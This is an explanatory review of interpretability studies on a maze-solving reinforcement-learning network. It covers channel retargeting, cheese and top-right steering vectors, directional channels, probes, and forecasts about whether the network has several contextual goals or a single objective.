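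When Mini and colleagues changed all eleven cheese-tracking channels at once, they needed to set each to only +1.0, much closer to channel 55's usual 0.6. This worked slightly better than setting channel 55 alone to +5.5. This is the best evidence against the worry that the large edit succeeded only by forcing the network into a strange state, because we wouldn't then expect much smaller changes to work as well. Later work on Heist, a game in which the agent collects keys and a gem, is less reassuring about single edits. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, reports that most successful edits at a single location needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and that the network had no dedicated channel for each target.

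### How well retargeting works

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. Since there is only one shortest path from the mouse's starting square to any target, they could take the probability of the correct action at each step and compute the geometric mean:

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a target is four steps away and the correct actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The product is 0.324, so the mouse walks straight to the target about 32% of the time. The normalized path probability is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable, because a path whose steps all have a probability of 0.75 scores 0.75 at any length.

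The researchers removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes, aimed an edit at each open square in turn, and computed the score for the path to that square. In the 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven channels. Removing the cheese reduced noise, but it also means the scores don't measure how well an edit competes with real cheese.

The score of 0.695 is a probability per step, not an overall success rate. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.695, the mouse takes all ten correctly only 2.6% of the time. At 0.647 per step, it does so 1.3% of the time. The small per-step gain from editing all eleven channels therefore about doubles the chance of taking all ten steps correctly.

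These percentages aren't success rates either. For example, a mouse that takes the correct step 70% of the time and otherwise stands still scores 0.70, but it always arrives eventually. A mouse that is certain to get nine of ten steps right, but has only a 2.6% chance of taking the right branch at the remaining one, scores 0.695 and usually goes the wrong way.

The averages also combine easy and hard targets, since some parts of the maze are much easier to steer to than others. If half the targets scored 0.95 and the other half 0.44, the average would still be 0.695, but a direct ten-step walk would succeed 60% of the time for the first half and 0.03% of the time for the second. The actual scores are closer to a mixture like this than to a uniform 0.695.

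A reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. Turner, who hadn't run the statistics, guessed that changing about 11 activations would work roughly 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The task treats "up" and "right" alike, so it isn't obvious why the top left should be so much easier, and the gap may just reflect the mazes he had watched.

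### Targets far from the route to the corner

Retargeting depends most on how far the target is from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. In the small maze drawn earlier, the square marked C is four steps off this path. Mini and colleagues measured this effect with an edit of +2.3 to the seven channels they considered most effective: 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on the path and below 0.3 for those 25 steps from it.

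They also applied the +5.5 edits to fifteen more mazes. The mouse often went to the top right when the target was far from its usual route, and in some mazes the edit didn't change the most probable path.

This is partly because the mouse already tends to go towards the top right, so a high score for a target on the way partly reflects the network's ordinary behaviour. To reach a target elsewhere, the mouse has to leave its usual route at a fork and keep moving away from it, so the edit has to outweigh the attraction of the top right at the fork and at each square after it.

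Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it to separate the effect of the edit from the mouse's existing habits. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edits help even where they usually fail to bring the mouse to the target.

Training probably contributes as well. The game places smaller mazes in the middle of the 25 × 25 grid, so the cheese in the training pictures always lay in a band between the centre and the top right. The later layers were therefore not trained to respond to a cheese signal in the bottom right or the top left. A separate study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), found channels near the end of the network that direct the mouse, often towards the corner when the cheese is outside the training region. A correct signal halfway through the network may therefore have little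 effect on the final action.

This also fits the regressions, in which distance from the corner made the mouse less likely to pursue real cheese. An edit that imitates cheese should also become less effective with distance. The comparison is imperfect because the published averages don't separate the effect of distance from that of maze size. Only large mazes contain targets very far from the route, and retargeting becomes less effective as mazes get larger. (Turner and colleagues first guessed the opposite after looking at three mazes.)

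### Why real cheese works better

For a final comparison, Mini and colleagues put real cheese on each target square and left the activations alone. This produced higher scores than editing either one channel or all eleven. They concluded that the network must have other cheese-finding circuits that they hadn't identified.

That is plausible, since they chose the channels by eye and the remaining 117 could easily contain weaker signals. Changing the cheese position made no clear difference in the test with random channels, which suggests that such signals aren't common or strong. But several channels with small effects would be easy to miss in an average over eleven channels.

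However, the edit could work less well than real cheese even if the team had found every relevant channel, because it is a crude imitation. Real cheese can affect up to 100 activations in each channel, and it produces values that the later layers received throughout training. The edit changes only one activation per channel and gives all eleven channels the same value.

Resampling could distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could copy the activations of all eleven channels from a run with real cheese on the target square into a run on the same maze without cheese. The eleven channels would then carry their full natural pattern, so if they still attracted the mouse less than real cheese does, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels. Mini and colleagues don't report this experiment, so it remains unknown how much of the cheese-seeking machinery lies outside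 the eleven channels.

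## What happens when a steering vector is added or subtracted?

Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese in most mazes, and adding the top-right vector often sends it to the top-right corner. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector does almost nothing. Each steering vector is the difference between the activations of two forward passes, which an experimenter adds to or subtracts from the activations of later passes.

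Steering vectors require less knowledge of the network than retargeting does, because researchers don't have to find the right channels first. The cheese vector was the first edit Turner tried, before the team knew about channel 55.

### Making the cheese vector

The team ran the network on a maze with the mouse on its starting square, deleted the cheese from the picture, and ran the network again:

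cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

Both sets of activations come from the layer with the eleven cheese-tracking channels, so the vector has 32,768 entries. In every later forward pass on that maze, the experimenter adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

modified activations = ordinary activations + α × cheese vector.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to 1 adds it.

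Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network with only two activations. The activations are (1, 3) when the cheese is present and (0, 2) when it is absent, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later stands on a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the network computes its action probabilities from those values.

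At the starting square, subtracting the vector has the same effect as deleting the cheese, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). But the vector stays the same as the mouse moves, and the cheese may affect the activations differently when the mouse is on another square. On the later square, deleting the cheese might have given (−1, −1) or something quite different.

### The effect at decision squares

In 100 mazes, Turner and colleagues measured the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square is towards the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the move towards the top-right corner, while the probabilities of other moves, such as turning back or standing still, barely changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of moving towards the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

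To test whether any disturbance of this size might stop the mouse from seeking the cheese, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same layer. This made the mouse's movements incoherent, but after the cheese vector is subtracted, the mouse still walks competently to the right or the top right.

A genuine cheese vector can have no effect in a maze other than the one it came from. For example, the vector from maze 0 did nothing in maze 3. The researchers number the mazes by the random seed that generates them.

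### Does subtraction just hide the cheese?

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. If so, a cheese vector should work in any maze with cheese in that place, whatever the walls look like. The vector from maze 0 did work in maze 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. Vectors also often worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction. This makes sense because one activation covers about one and a half squares, so a two-square move shifts the cheese's pattern by little more than one activation.

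If the hypothesis is right, subtracting the vector should also make the mouse behave as if the cheese weren't there. To check this, the team drew an arrow on every square of the maze. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. In mazes 0 and 12, the arrows were almost identical whether the team deleted the cheese or subtracted the vector, but they differed in a few mazes, including maze 7. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is an important part of what the vector does, but not all of it.

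The number of mazes compared isn't reported. The arrows also lose some information, because they reduce five action probabilities to two numbers. A mouse that is equally likely to go left or right gets the same arrow as one that stands still.

The network's design partly explains the close match. At this layer, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only a 10 × 10 patch of each channel, which spans about 16 maze squares, and the same is true of the mouse. If the two are more than about 16 squares apart, horizontally or vertically, no activation depends on both. If the cheese is that far from both the mouse's starting square and its current one, subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as deleting the cheese. The two edits can differ only when the mouse is closer than that or started closer, which is always the case in maze 7 because it is only 5 × 5.

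A commenter on the first post expected the subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network, up to the layer where it starts planning its moves. Subtracting the cheese vector from the input picture, after all, would simply erase the cheese. In the discussion below his follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner recalled trying every layer and getting good results only from this one, though he hadn't checked recently. This is plausible for later layers, which combine information about the mouse with information about the cheese. It is hard to believe of the earliest layers, where each activation depends on such a small area that the subtraction should erase the cheese almost perfectly. (Layers inside a residual unit are an exception, because the unit adds its original input back in, cheese included.)

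### The cheese vector in the other networks

Turner deliberately avoided looking at results from the other fourteen networks before making a forecast. He gave an 80% probability that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them. By "work" he meant that, in a maze where the mouse normally goes to the cheese, the subtraction would greatly reduce the number of arrows pointing towards the cheese.

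Turner found that subtracting the steering vector worked in every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The *n* = 1 network never does, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The *n* = 2 network rarely does, which made its result somewhat ambiguous. In the *n* = 14 network, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, and Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might suit that network better.

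The forecast was correct and, as Turner put it, a bit too pessimistic. But all fifteen networks have the same design, so subtracting the vector should have nearly the same effect on each of them as removing the cheese from the maze, whatever goals they learned. The replication shows that the method is reliable but provides little new evidence about how the networks choose between targets.

### The top-right vector

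Turner's early attempts to find other useful vectors had failed. A colleague argued that if the technique was as general as Turner hoped, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. His first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

It came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the top-right square it can reach is closer to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner therefore edited a maze to open a path to that corner and computed

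top-right vector = activations in the edited maze − activations in the original maze,

with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese unchanged. The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues prints the subtraction the other way round and leaves the cheese out of the edited maze. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both use the order given here. The path matters, because in Turner's experience an isolated open square in the corner isn't enough.

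In maze 0, where the mouse normally stops well below the corner, adding the top-right vector sends it to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues also found a strong effect at decision squares across 100 mazes. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and it had none in maze 1. Turner didn't know why, but maze 1 is only 3 × 3, so the mouse has little to decide there.

A larger coefficient doesn't always produce a stronger effect. In maze 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. At five times the vector, the mouse still went up the right-most column to the corner. At ten times, its behaviour was mostly back to normal, apart from a greater tendency to go up in that column. At twenty times, it mainly moved down or left. Turner described the attraction as highly adjustable, but these examples support that only for coefficients up to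 about 1. Mini and colleagues tried to optimize the coefficients of both vectors and found no appreciable improvement over plain addition and subtraction.

Raising the coefficient moves the activations further along a straight line. According to *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, this kind of steering works when the concept lies on a straight line in the model's activations. That may hold for the top-right vector over a short distance but not further out, where the activations no longer resemble those of any real maze.

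The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector does. The one from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but not quite reach the corner. The vector from maze 1 attracted the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze 60. The game draws a 3 × 3 maze in the middle of the picture, so we might expect this if the vector marks a place in the picture rather than the idea of "top right".

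### Why the opposite edits do nothing

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect across the 100 mazes. The team had first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. There was room for such an increase, since the mouse ignores the cheese in many mazes. Subtracting the top-right vector also did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

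Grietzer explains the first of these results by hypothesizing that the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal in the same place adds nothing. A commenter on Turner's post extended the idea to the top-right vector, suggesting that adding it makes the network see a path to the corner that doesn't exist, while subtracting it does nothing because there is no such path to remove.

The extra signal from adding the cheese vector could well be redundant, because the vector adds the whole natural pattern to a network that already has it. Retargeting seems to contradict this, since an activation of +5.5 in channel 55 redirected the mouse better than a natural value would. But the large value may only have made up for the missing parts of the pattern that real cheese produces.

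Another commenter objected to the account of the top-right vector. The network presumably uses information about paths to compute how attractive the corner is. If the vector changes that attraction directly, subtracting it should weaken the attraction whether or not the maze has a path to the corner. The disagreement is about whether activations at this layer represent a path or an attraction. Mini and colleagues favour the view that they represent something like an attraction, and hypothesize that the vector raises the priority of going to the top right.

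The path account fits the network's design better. Each activation at this layer depends only on the nearby part of the maze. The two mazes used to make the vector differ only in the added path, so the vector is zero away from that path. For the same reason, no activation at this layer can yet reflect how the corner compares with everything else in a large maze. Activations near the corner could still represent something more abstract than open squares, such as how far up the mouse could get.

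A third explanation involves the ReLU, an operation between the network's layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. If an activation is 0.2, subtracting 1 and subtracting 2 both give zero after the ReLU. This could explain why subtracting the top-right vector does nothing, if the activations are already near or below zero. It can't explain why adding the cheese vector does nothing, because a ReLU has no upper limit. It may not fully explain the subtraction result either, because negative values can reach later layers through the connections that bypass the ReLUs in each residual unit.

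The perceptual account explains why each vector works on one side of a zero coefficient and fails on the other. One commenter found this odd, since zero is an arbitrary point for a complicated function. On the perceptual account, the unedited picture already contains the cheese and lacks the path, so adding the cheese or removing the path would change nothing.

In the one known exception, adding the cheese vector to the *n* = 6 network increased cheese-seeking in maze 0. Perhaps that network's response to cheese isn't yet at its maximum, but a single maze is too little evidence to tell.

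### Using both vectors at once

An experimenter can add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector in the same forward pass. In the example Mini and colleagues show, the mouse ignores the cheese and is attracted to the corner. They were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other. The result made Turner more hopeful about steering language models in a similar way.

Turner called the combined effects roughly additive. A commenter turned this into a test:

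change from both edits = change from the cheese vector + change from the top-right vector.

Turner's evidence consists of arrow diagrams, and he reports no measurements of this kind. The equation can't hold for large changes in probability. If each edit alone raised the probability of heading for the corner from 0.2 to 0.8, the equation would require the two together to raise it to 1.4.

Combining the two vectors shows that an experimenter can separately change how strongly the cheese and the corner attract the mouse without ruining its ability to walk through a maze. Shard theory requires this to be possible. But the vectors change activations around different places in the picture, at least when the cheese is far from the corner. Combining them may be much like erasing the cheese and drawing a new corridor, and a network with a single objective could respond sensibly to both changes.

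In a commenter's deliberately oversimplified example, the mouse values a square at *x* + *y*, its distance to the right plus its distance upwards, with a bonus of 10 for cheese. If the best reachable corner is at (6, 6) and the cheese is at (4, 4), the corner is worth 12 and the cheese is worth 18, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is hidden, the mouse goes to the corner. If the cheese stays visible but the mouse falsely sees a path to (10, 10), that corner is worth 20, so the mouse again heads for the corner. Either edit, or both together, can redirect the mouse without changing its objective.

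Turner would still describe these effects as changes in motivation, since he counts a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in its cheese-seeking motivation. Hiding the cheese weakens a motivation in that sense, but it doesn't show whether the later layers contain separate circuits for pursuing the cheese and the corner, or one circuit that compares them.

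## What have later studies of the same network found?

Near the end of the *n* = 5 network, individual channels push the mouse in particular directions. They push it towards the cheese when the cheese is in the training region, but often towards the corner when it isn't. Later work also found that in mazes without walls the mouse heads for the corner only from some places, and that the cheese affects the mouse's moves much more when the mouse is near it. These studies are smaller than the 2023 paper, and some of their conclusions come from single mazes.

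### Channels for "up" and "right"

The eleven cheese-tracking channels are about halfway through the network. Jan Betley's *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) instead studied the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers.

Betley made two mazes that differ by a single wall. The mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The later layers can't use an activation that is the same in both mazes to determine which way to go, so he looked for activations that differed, and channel 121 stood out. He then rotated both mazes, which gave him eight in all, and added up the channel's activations in each. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

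For a larger test, he put the mouse on the decision square of 25 × 25 mazes and kept those where channel 121 summed to more than 30. He collected 1,000 with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In all of them, either the path to the cheese or the path to the corner led up. He repeated the analysis for channel 73, which responds to "right", and got very similar results.

In this table, "that way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73:

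| Channel | Cheese in training region? | Cheese that way, mouse goes | Cheese that way, mouse doesn't | Corner that way, mouse goes | Corner that way, mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Yes | 99.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 121 | No | 34.7% | 4.4% | 60.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 | Yes | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 | No | 33% | 0% | 65% | 2% |

When channel 121 had a high value, the cheese was almost always up if it was in the training region, but in only 39.1% of mazes if it was elsewhere. The mouse still went up in 95.1% of the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 99.7% of those with the cheese in the training region. Betley interprets this to mean that the fully connected layers treat a high value as a sign that the path to the cheese is up, which was nearly always correct in training.

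The contrast between the two sets is probably somewhat exaggerated. Betley points out that decision squares are on average closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and he didn't control for this. The path to the top-right corner should also lead up more often than the path to randomly placed cheese, regardless of channel 121's activation. Some of the corner's 60.9% share therefore reflects the layout of the mazes, and the post doesn't give the share for mazes where the activation is low.

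Betley also found that channel 121 is less likely to point to the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner. This agrees with the behavioural regressions and identifies one place in the network where the effect appears.

### Removing the push upwards

To test whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up, Betley set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes of size 15 × 15 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. (In 25 × 25 mazes, the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese there.) The mouse starts in the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese, so he predicted that removing an upward push would help.

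| | Original network finds cheese | Original network misses cheese |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds cheese with channel 121 at zero** | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| **Misses cheese with channel 121 at zero** | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The four figures add up to 98%, and the post doesn't explain the missing 2%, but the gap is too small to affect the conclusion. Zeroing the channel turned failure into success in 157 mazes and success into failure in 35, a difference far too large to be chance. General damage to the network is also an unlikely explanation, because it would tend to make the mouse worse at finding cheese.

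This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse up, but weaker evidence for Betley's broader suggestion that researchers may be able to trace goal misgeneralization to specific channels. The mouse still missed the cheese in almost half of the mazes. Channel 121 also helps the mouse find cheese near the top right, so removing it would presumably hurt performance there, but Betley doesn't report testing this.

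### Adding up the pushes

Betley hypothesizes that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different inputs and pushes toward a particular move, and that the last layers combine these pushes. The mouse would go to the cheese if the total push along the path to the cheese is larger than that along the path to the corner.

For example, suppose that channels 121 and 71 push up with strengths of 5 and 2, and that channel 73 pushes right with a strength of 6. (These strengths are made up.) The mouse goes up, because the total upward push is 7. If an experimenter sets channel 121 to zero, the upward push falls to 2 and the mouse goes right. The real fully connected layers may combine the pushes in a more complicated way than addition, and Betley didn't work out how.

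He listed the ten channels with the largest effects in his original mazes:

| Apparent meaning | Channels |
|---|---|
| Up | 121, 71 |
| Right | 73 |
| Left | 80, 112 |
| Down | 17, 123 |
| Up or left | 35 |
| Up or right | 7 |
| Down or left | 21 |

He confirmed only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other labels are tentative.

Betley also zeroed 16 channels at once, the ones that seemed most important in his original pair of mazes. The action probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. He took this as a sign that the network spreads the information over many channels. He notes that the test isn't very good, because zero is an abnormal value for some of the channels he zeroed. Channel 7, for instance, normally ranges from about 20 to 55. Still, the result resembles what Turner and colleagues found halfway through the network, where zeroing channel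 55 only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese.

The directional channels also complicate the 2023 account. Halfway through the network, an experimenter can edit channels that track one target, the cheese, but at the last convolutional layer, the same "up" channel helps the mouse reach the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. If the network has separate shards for the cheese and the corner, they must either be separate at an earlier stage or combine the same late channels differently.

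A reader of Betley's post thought his hypothesis was basically shard theory, since it has several circuits that become active in different contexts and jointly determine the decision. Betley agreed that the theory fitted well and said he hadn't thought of it while writing. (Whether a push in one direction counts as part of a goal is a separate question.)

His hypothesis doesn't explain why the channels point to the corner. He makes what he calls a wild guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then gradually learned to go to the cheese. On this account, once the mouse reached the cheese every time, nothing in training removed what was left of the earlier goal. Examining copies of the network saved at different stages of training could test this, but he didn't do so.

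### Mazes without walls

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a project from an AI alignment course, investigates whether cheese influences the mouse only when the mouse is near it. The researcher removed every wall from a 15 × 15 maze and drew the same kind of arrow diagram that Turner's team used for ordinary mazes.

Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when near the other edges and corners of the maze. In the middle, the arrows had no consistent direction. If the network were simply aiming for the top-right corner, the arrows should have pointed there from everywhere.

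The researcher then put cheese in each of the four corners and near the centre. Each time, the arrows changed a lot near the cheese and very little far away. This was true even for the top-right corner, where the cheese had often been during training.

The patchy attraction to the corner supports the suspicion of Turner and colleagues that the network's goals are more complex than they first assumed. But an empty maze is a very unusual input for this network. Betley noticed that, if rows and columns are numbered from zero, the maze generator always makes squares with two even coordinates open and squares with two odd coordinates wall. Every ordinary 15 × 15 maze has exactly 127 open squares. The empty maze has 225, including 49 that would otherwise always be wall. The aimless arrows in the middle could mean that the attraction to the corner depends on context, or just that the network handles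 such an unfamiliar image poorly.

The study presents the local effect of cheese as support for the 2023 claim that straight-line distance matters separately from walking distance. This support is weak, because without walls the two distances are nearly the same. The researcher could still have used the small difference between them. Cheese four squares away diagonally and cheese eight squares away along a row are both 8 steps away, but their straight-line distances are 5.7 and 8 squares. If straight-line distance matters by itself, the diagonal cheese should have more effect. The study doesn't report this comparison.

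### Reading the cheese from the activations

If cheese affects the mouse only nearby, information about distant cheese might disappear from the network's activations at some point in the forward pass. The researcher expected this to happen suddenly in a late layer and tested for it with probes, which are small models that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations without changing the network. The probes were logistic regressions trained to predict whether the maze contained any cheese. The data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions in the empty maze, and half the examples had no cheese.

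The prediction failed. With enough activations, the probes were perfectly accurate in most layers and still 90% accurate at the policy head. The researcher also limited each probe to the activations most closely correlated with the presence of cheese. Accurate detection required more than 100 activations after the first residual unit, more than 50 after the second, and only one after the third, where the eleven cheese-tracking channels are.

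The size of the maze helps to explain this result. The area that affects a central activation at this layer is about 16 squares wide, so it covers all of a 15 × 15 maze. It would cover less than half of a 25 × 25 maze, and a single activation couldn't detect cheese everywhere in it.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information in a form that a simple model can read, but not that the network uses it. For example, the input picture contains the cheese's exact position even if the network ignores it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

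*High-level interpretability* (2023), which used probes on other networks from the same family, originally treated a probe's score as a measure of how much information a layer contains about the cheese. A reader pointed out that no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the picture does, because every layer computes its activations from the picture. A later layer can only make the information easier to read, and the post now includes this correction.

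In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues (2024) had a different problem with probes, in agents that play Pong. They trained probes without labels to find the agent's estimate of how well it would do, but in some layers the probes instead detected which side the ball was on.

*High-level interpretability* compares probes on the *n* = 15 network, the *n* = 1 network and an untrained network with the same design. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese best in the *n* = 15 network, as expected for a network that needs this information. But some probes did better than chance even in the untrained network, probably because convolutional layers preserve the layout of the picture. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* doesn't include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of its near-perfect detection is due to training.

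The 90% at the policy head is more informative than the other scores, because the policy head's outputs determine the action probabilities. If the cheese doesn't change these outputs at all, no probe can detect it there. Suppose the cheese changes them in a share *f* of the examples that contain cheese. Since half of all examples contain none, the best possible accuracy is

0.5 + 0.5 × *f*.

An accuracy of 90% therefore requires *f* to be at least 0.8. If the cheese affected the mouse only from within four squares horizontally and vertically, *f* would be about 0.26 and the best possible accuracy about 63%. So the cheese must affect the outputs across most of the maze, even though the effect is usually too small to see in the arrows. Its influence is local only in that it is much stronger nearby.

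### How quickly the effect of cheese fades

The researcher also measured the effect of cheese on each layer directly. With the cheese in the bottom-left corner, the mouse moved one square at a time along the diagonal from the square next to the cheese to the opposite corner. At each position, the researcher computed a cheese vector for each layer and divided its size by the square root of the number of activations to get a typical effect per activation.

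In the early layers, this effect was about the same wherever the mouse was. Starting in the third block, it depended on the mouse's distance from the cheese, most strongly in the fully connected layer. In that layer, the effect was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four diagonal squares away.

These measurements agree with the finding that the mouse is less likely to pursue distant cheese, but the figure of four squares may not apply elsewhere. The bottom-left corner is as far as possible from where the cheese was in training, and the 2023 regressions suggest that cheese there should be especially unattractive. The fully connected layer also feeds the value head, so part of its response to nearby cheese may reflect a higher estimate of future reward rather than the choice of a move.

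A second set of probes, scored by R², were trained to predict the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. Probes on early layers scored poorly. At the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a probe given 10,000 activations reached 0.98. The first residual unit of the third block gave the best results overall, including for probes given only one activation, and scores fell sharply at the policy head.

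A probe for straight-line distance would also do well if the network computed walking distance, since the two are so similar in an empty maze. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the network computes straight-line distance, or that it uses it to decide whether to pursue the cheese. The researcher suggested finding the distance signal in the third block and editing it to see whether the mouse's behaviour changes, but didn't try this. The researcher acknowledged that the study provides no causal evidence, and that it covers one network, one maze size and situations far outside the training data.

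### Saliency maps of single mazes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) applied several standard methods to one of the maze networks. They don't say which one, but they discuss channel 55, which suggests the *n* = 5 network. Its policy head has 15 outputs for only five different actions. Seven of the outputs leave the agent where it is, so the probability of staying put is the sum of their probabilities.

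They first checked whether the mouse has a simple habit of going up. In a maze without cheese, it went up with more than 80% probability. In another maze, where it could either go up or get closer to the top-right corner by going left, it went left with 96% probability. A fixed habit of going up can't explain the second result, which agrees with the 2023 finding that the mouse navigates competently towards the top right.

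Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that contribute most to the network's output. In one maze, with the cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right, but the cheese only faintly. The mouse went right with a probability of 69%. In another maze, the map highlighted the area near the cheese, yet the mouse moved away from it towards the corner.

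This puzzled them, and they considered whether the corner might be a subgoal, a place the mouse goes before heading to the cheese. To test this, they put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The mouse moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, the way to the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. The remaining 40% or so must be for actions that leave it in the corner, since it can't move up or right from there. This result is evidence against the subgoal idea, although one maze can't rule it out.

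A simpler explanation for the puzzle is that a saliency map highlights areas that matter to the output without showing which action they favour. The cheese could be making the mouse less likely to go towards the corner, but not by enough to change its choice.

Trim and Grayston's findings on individual channels are easier to reconcile with the other studies. In the first layer, channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none obviously responded to the mouse or the cheese. In a convolutional layer of the next block, some channels picked out the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese. But when they grouped positions in the first layer by their values across all 64 channels, the cheese appeared as a distinct kind of position. The probes gave a similar result, since they needed many activations to detect the cheese in early layers but only one halfway through the network.

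The grouping method became less useful deeper in the network. In the second convolutional layer, information about the mouse seemed to spread along the paths around it. This could be the start of a search for a route, but Trim and Grayston consider the evidence too unclear to say. At the layer with channel 55, their automatic method put most positions into one large group and left many others in groups of their own, a result they couldn't interpret.

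More recent studies of goal misgeneralization in mazes use newly trained agents. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another maze task from Langosco and colleagues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze with cheese in the top-left corner, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 × 8 mazes with coloured shapes as goals.

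## Did shard theory predict the results better than its rivals?

Shard theory did better than the view that reinforcement learning produces a pure reward maximizer, which wrongly predicts that the network would always go to the cheese. However, none of the readers who made forecasts expected a pure reward maximizer. The forecasts help much less in comparing shard theory with the view that the network plans for a single objective. Most of the questions could easily have had the same answer under both theories, and the question that best separates them still has no clear answer.

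### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

Before releasing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted a long questionnaire about the *n* = 5 network. His team had finished its first round of experiments, and each member had written down predictions along the way. He described the network and its training, asked readers to post their answers before reading anyone else's, and promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

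The questions covered where the mouse would go, how far the team could change its behaviour by editing activations, and what kind of goals the network had. Turner later said he had included some questions only to avoid giving away the findings, which is why many of them were never answered.

Seven commenters gave numerical forecasts. Five answered at least part of the question about the network's goals, which asked for credences adding up to 100%. The last column shows their credence that the team would conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner.

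| Commenter | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Team concludes two sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked with the team about its results | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Expected a search spreading out from the mouse and the cheese | 0.5% | No number | 99% | No number |
| Expected filters that push the mouse up and right | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Answered an earlier version of the questions | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
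| Had studied the game Heist | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% |

The first commenter tried to answer as if they knew nothing about the results. The Heist researcher didn't say whether they had seen the maze results. Of the other two commenters, one answered only a few questions and the other wrote a separate set of predictions about small and large mazes.

Four of the five respondents thought a single objective unlikely, and *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* cites this in support of its conclusion. But only one of the four considered several contextual goals the most likely answer. The other three preferred "something weirder", and the questionnaire had no rule for distinguishing the two answers. When the team found that the mouse sometimes settles at neither the cheese nor the corner, supporters of either answer could reasonably have claimed success.

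### Predicting where the mouse goes

All six commenters who described the behaviour they expected thought the mouse would mainly head for the top right, at least in large mazes, and go for the cheese when it was close enough. This was roughly right, but they seem to have underestimated how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, which reaches it in about 70% of the mazes that force a choice.

The commenter who used the earlier version would have been surprised if the mouse got more than 30% of the cheese in "the other two quadrants", presumably the top left and bottom right. If cheese were equally common in all four quadrants, a 30% success rate in those two would limit overall success to 65%, even if the mouse always reached the cheese in the rest.

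The same commenter was the only one to put numbers on the individual distances. The questionnaire asked whether each would matter after controlling for the others:

| The mouse takes the cheese more often when... | Credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square in steps | 92% | Yes by itself, but the sign reverses with controls |
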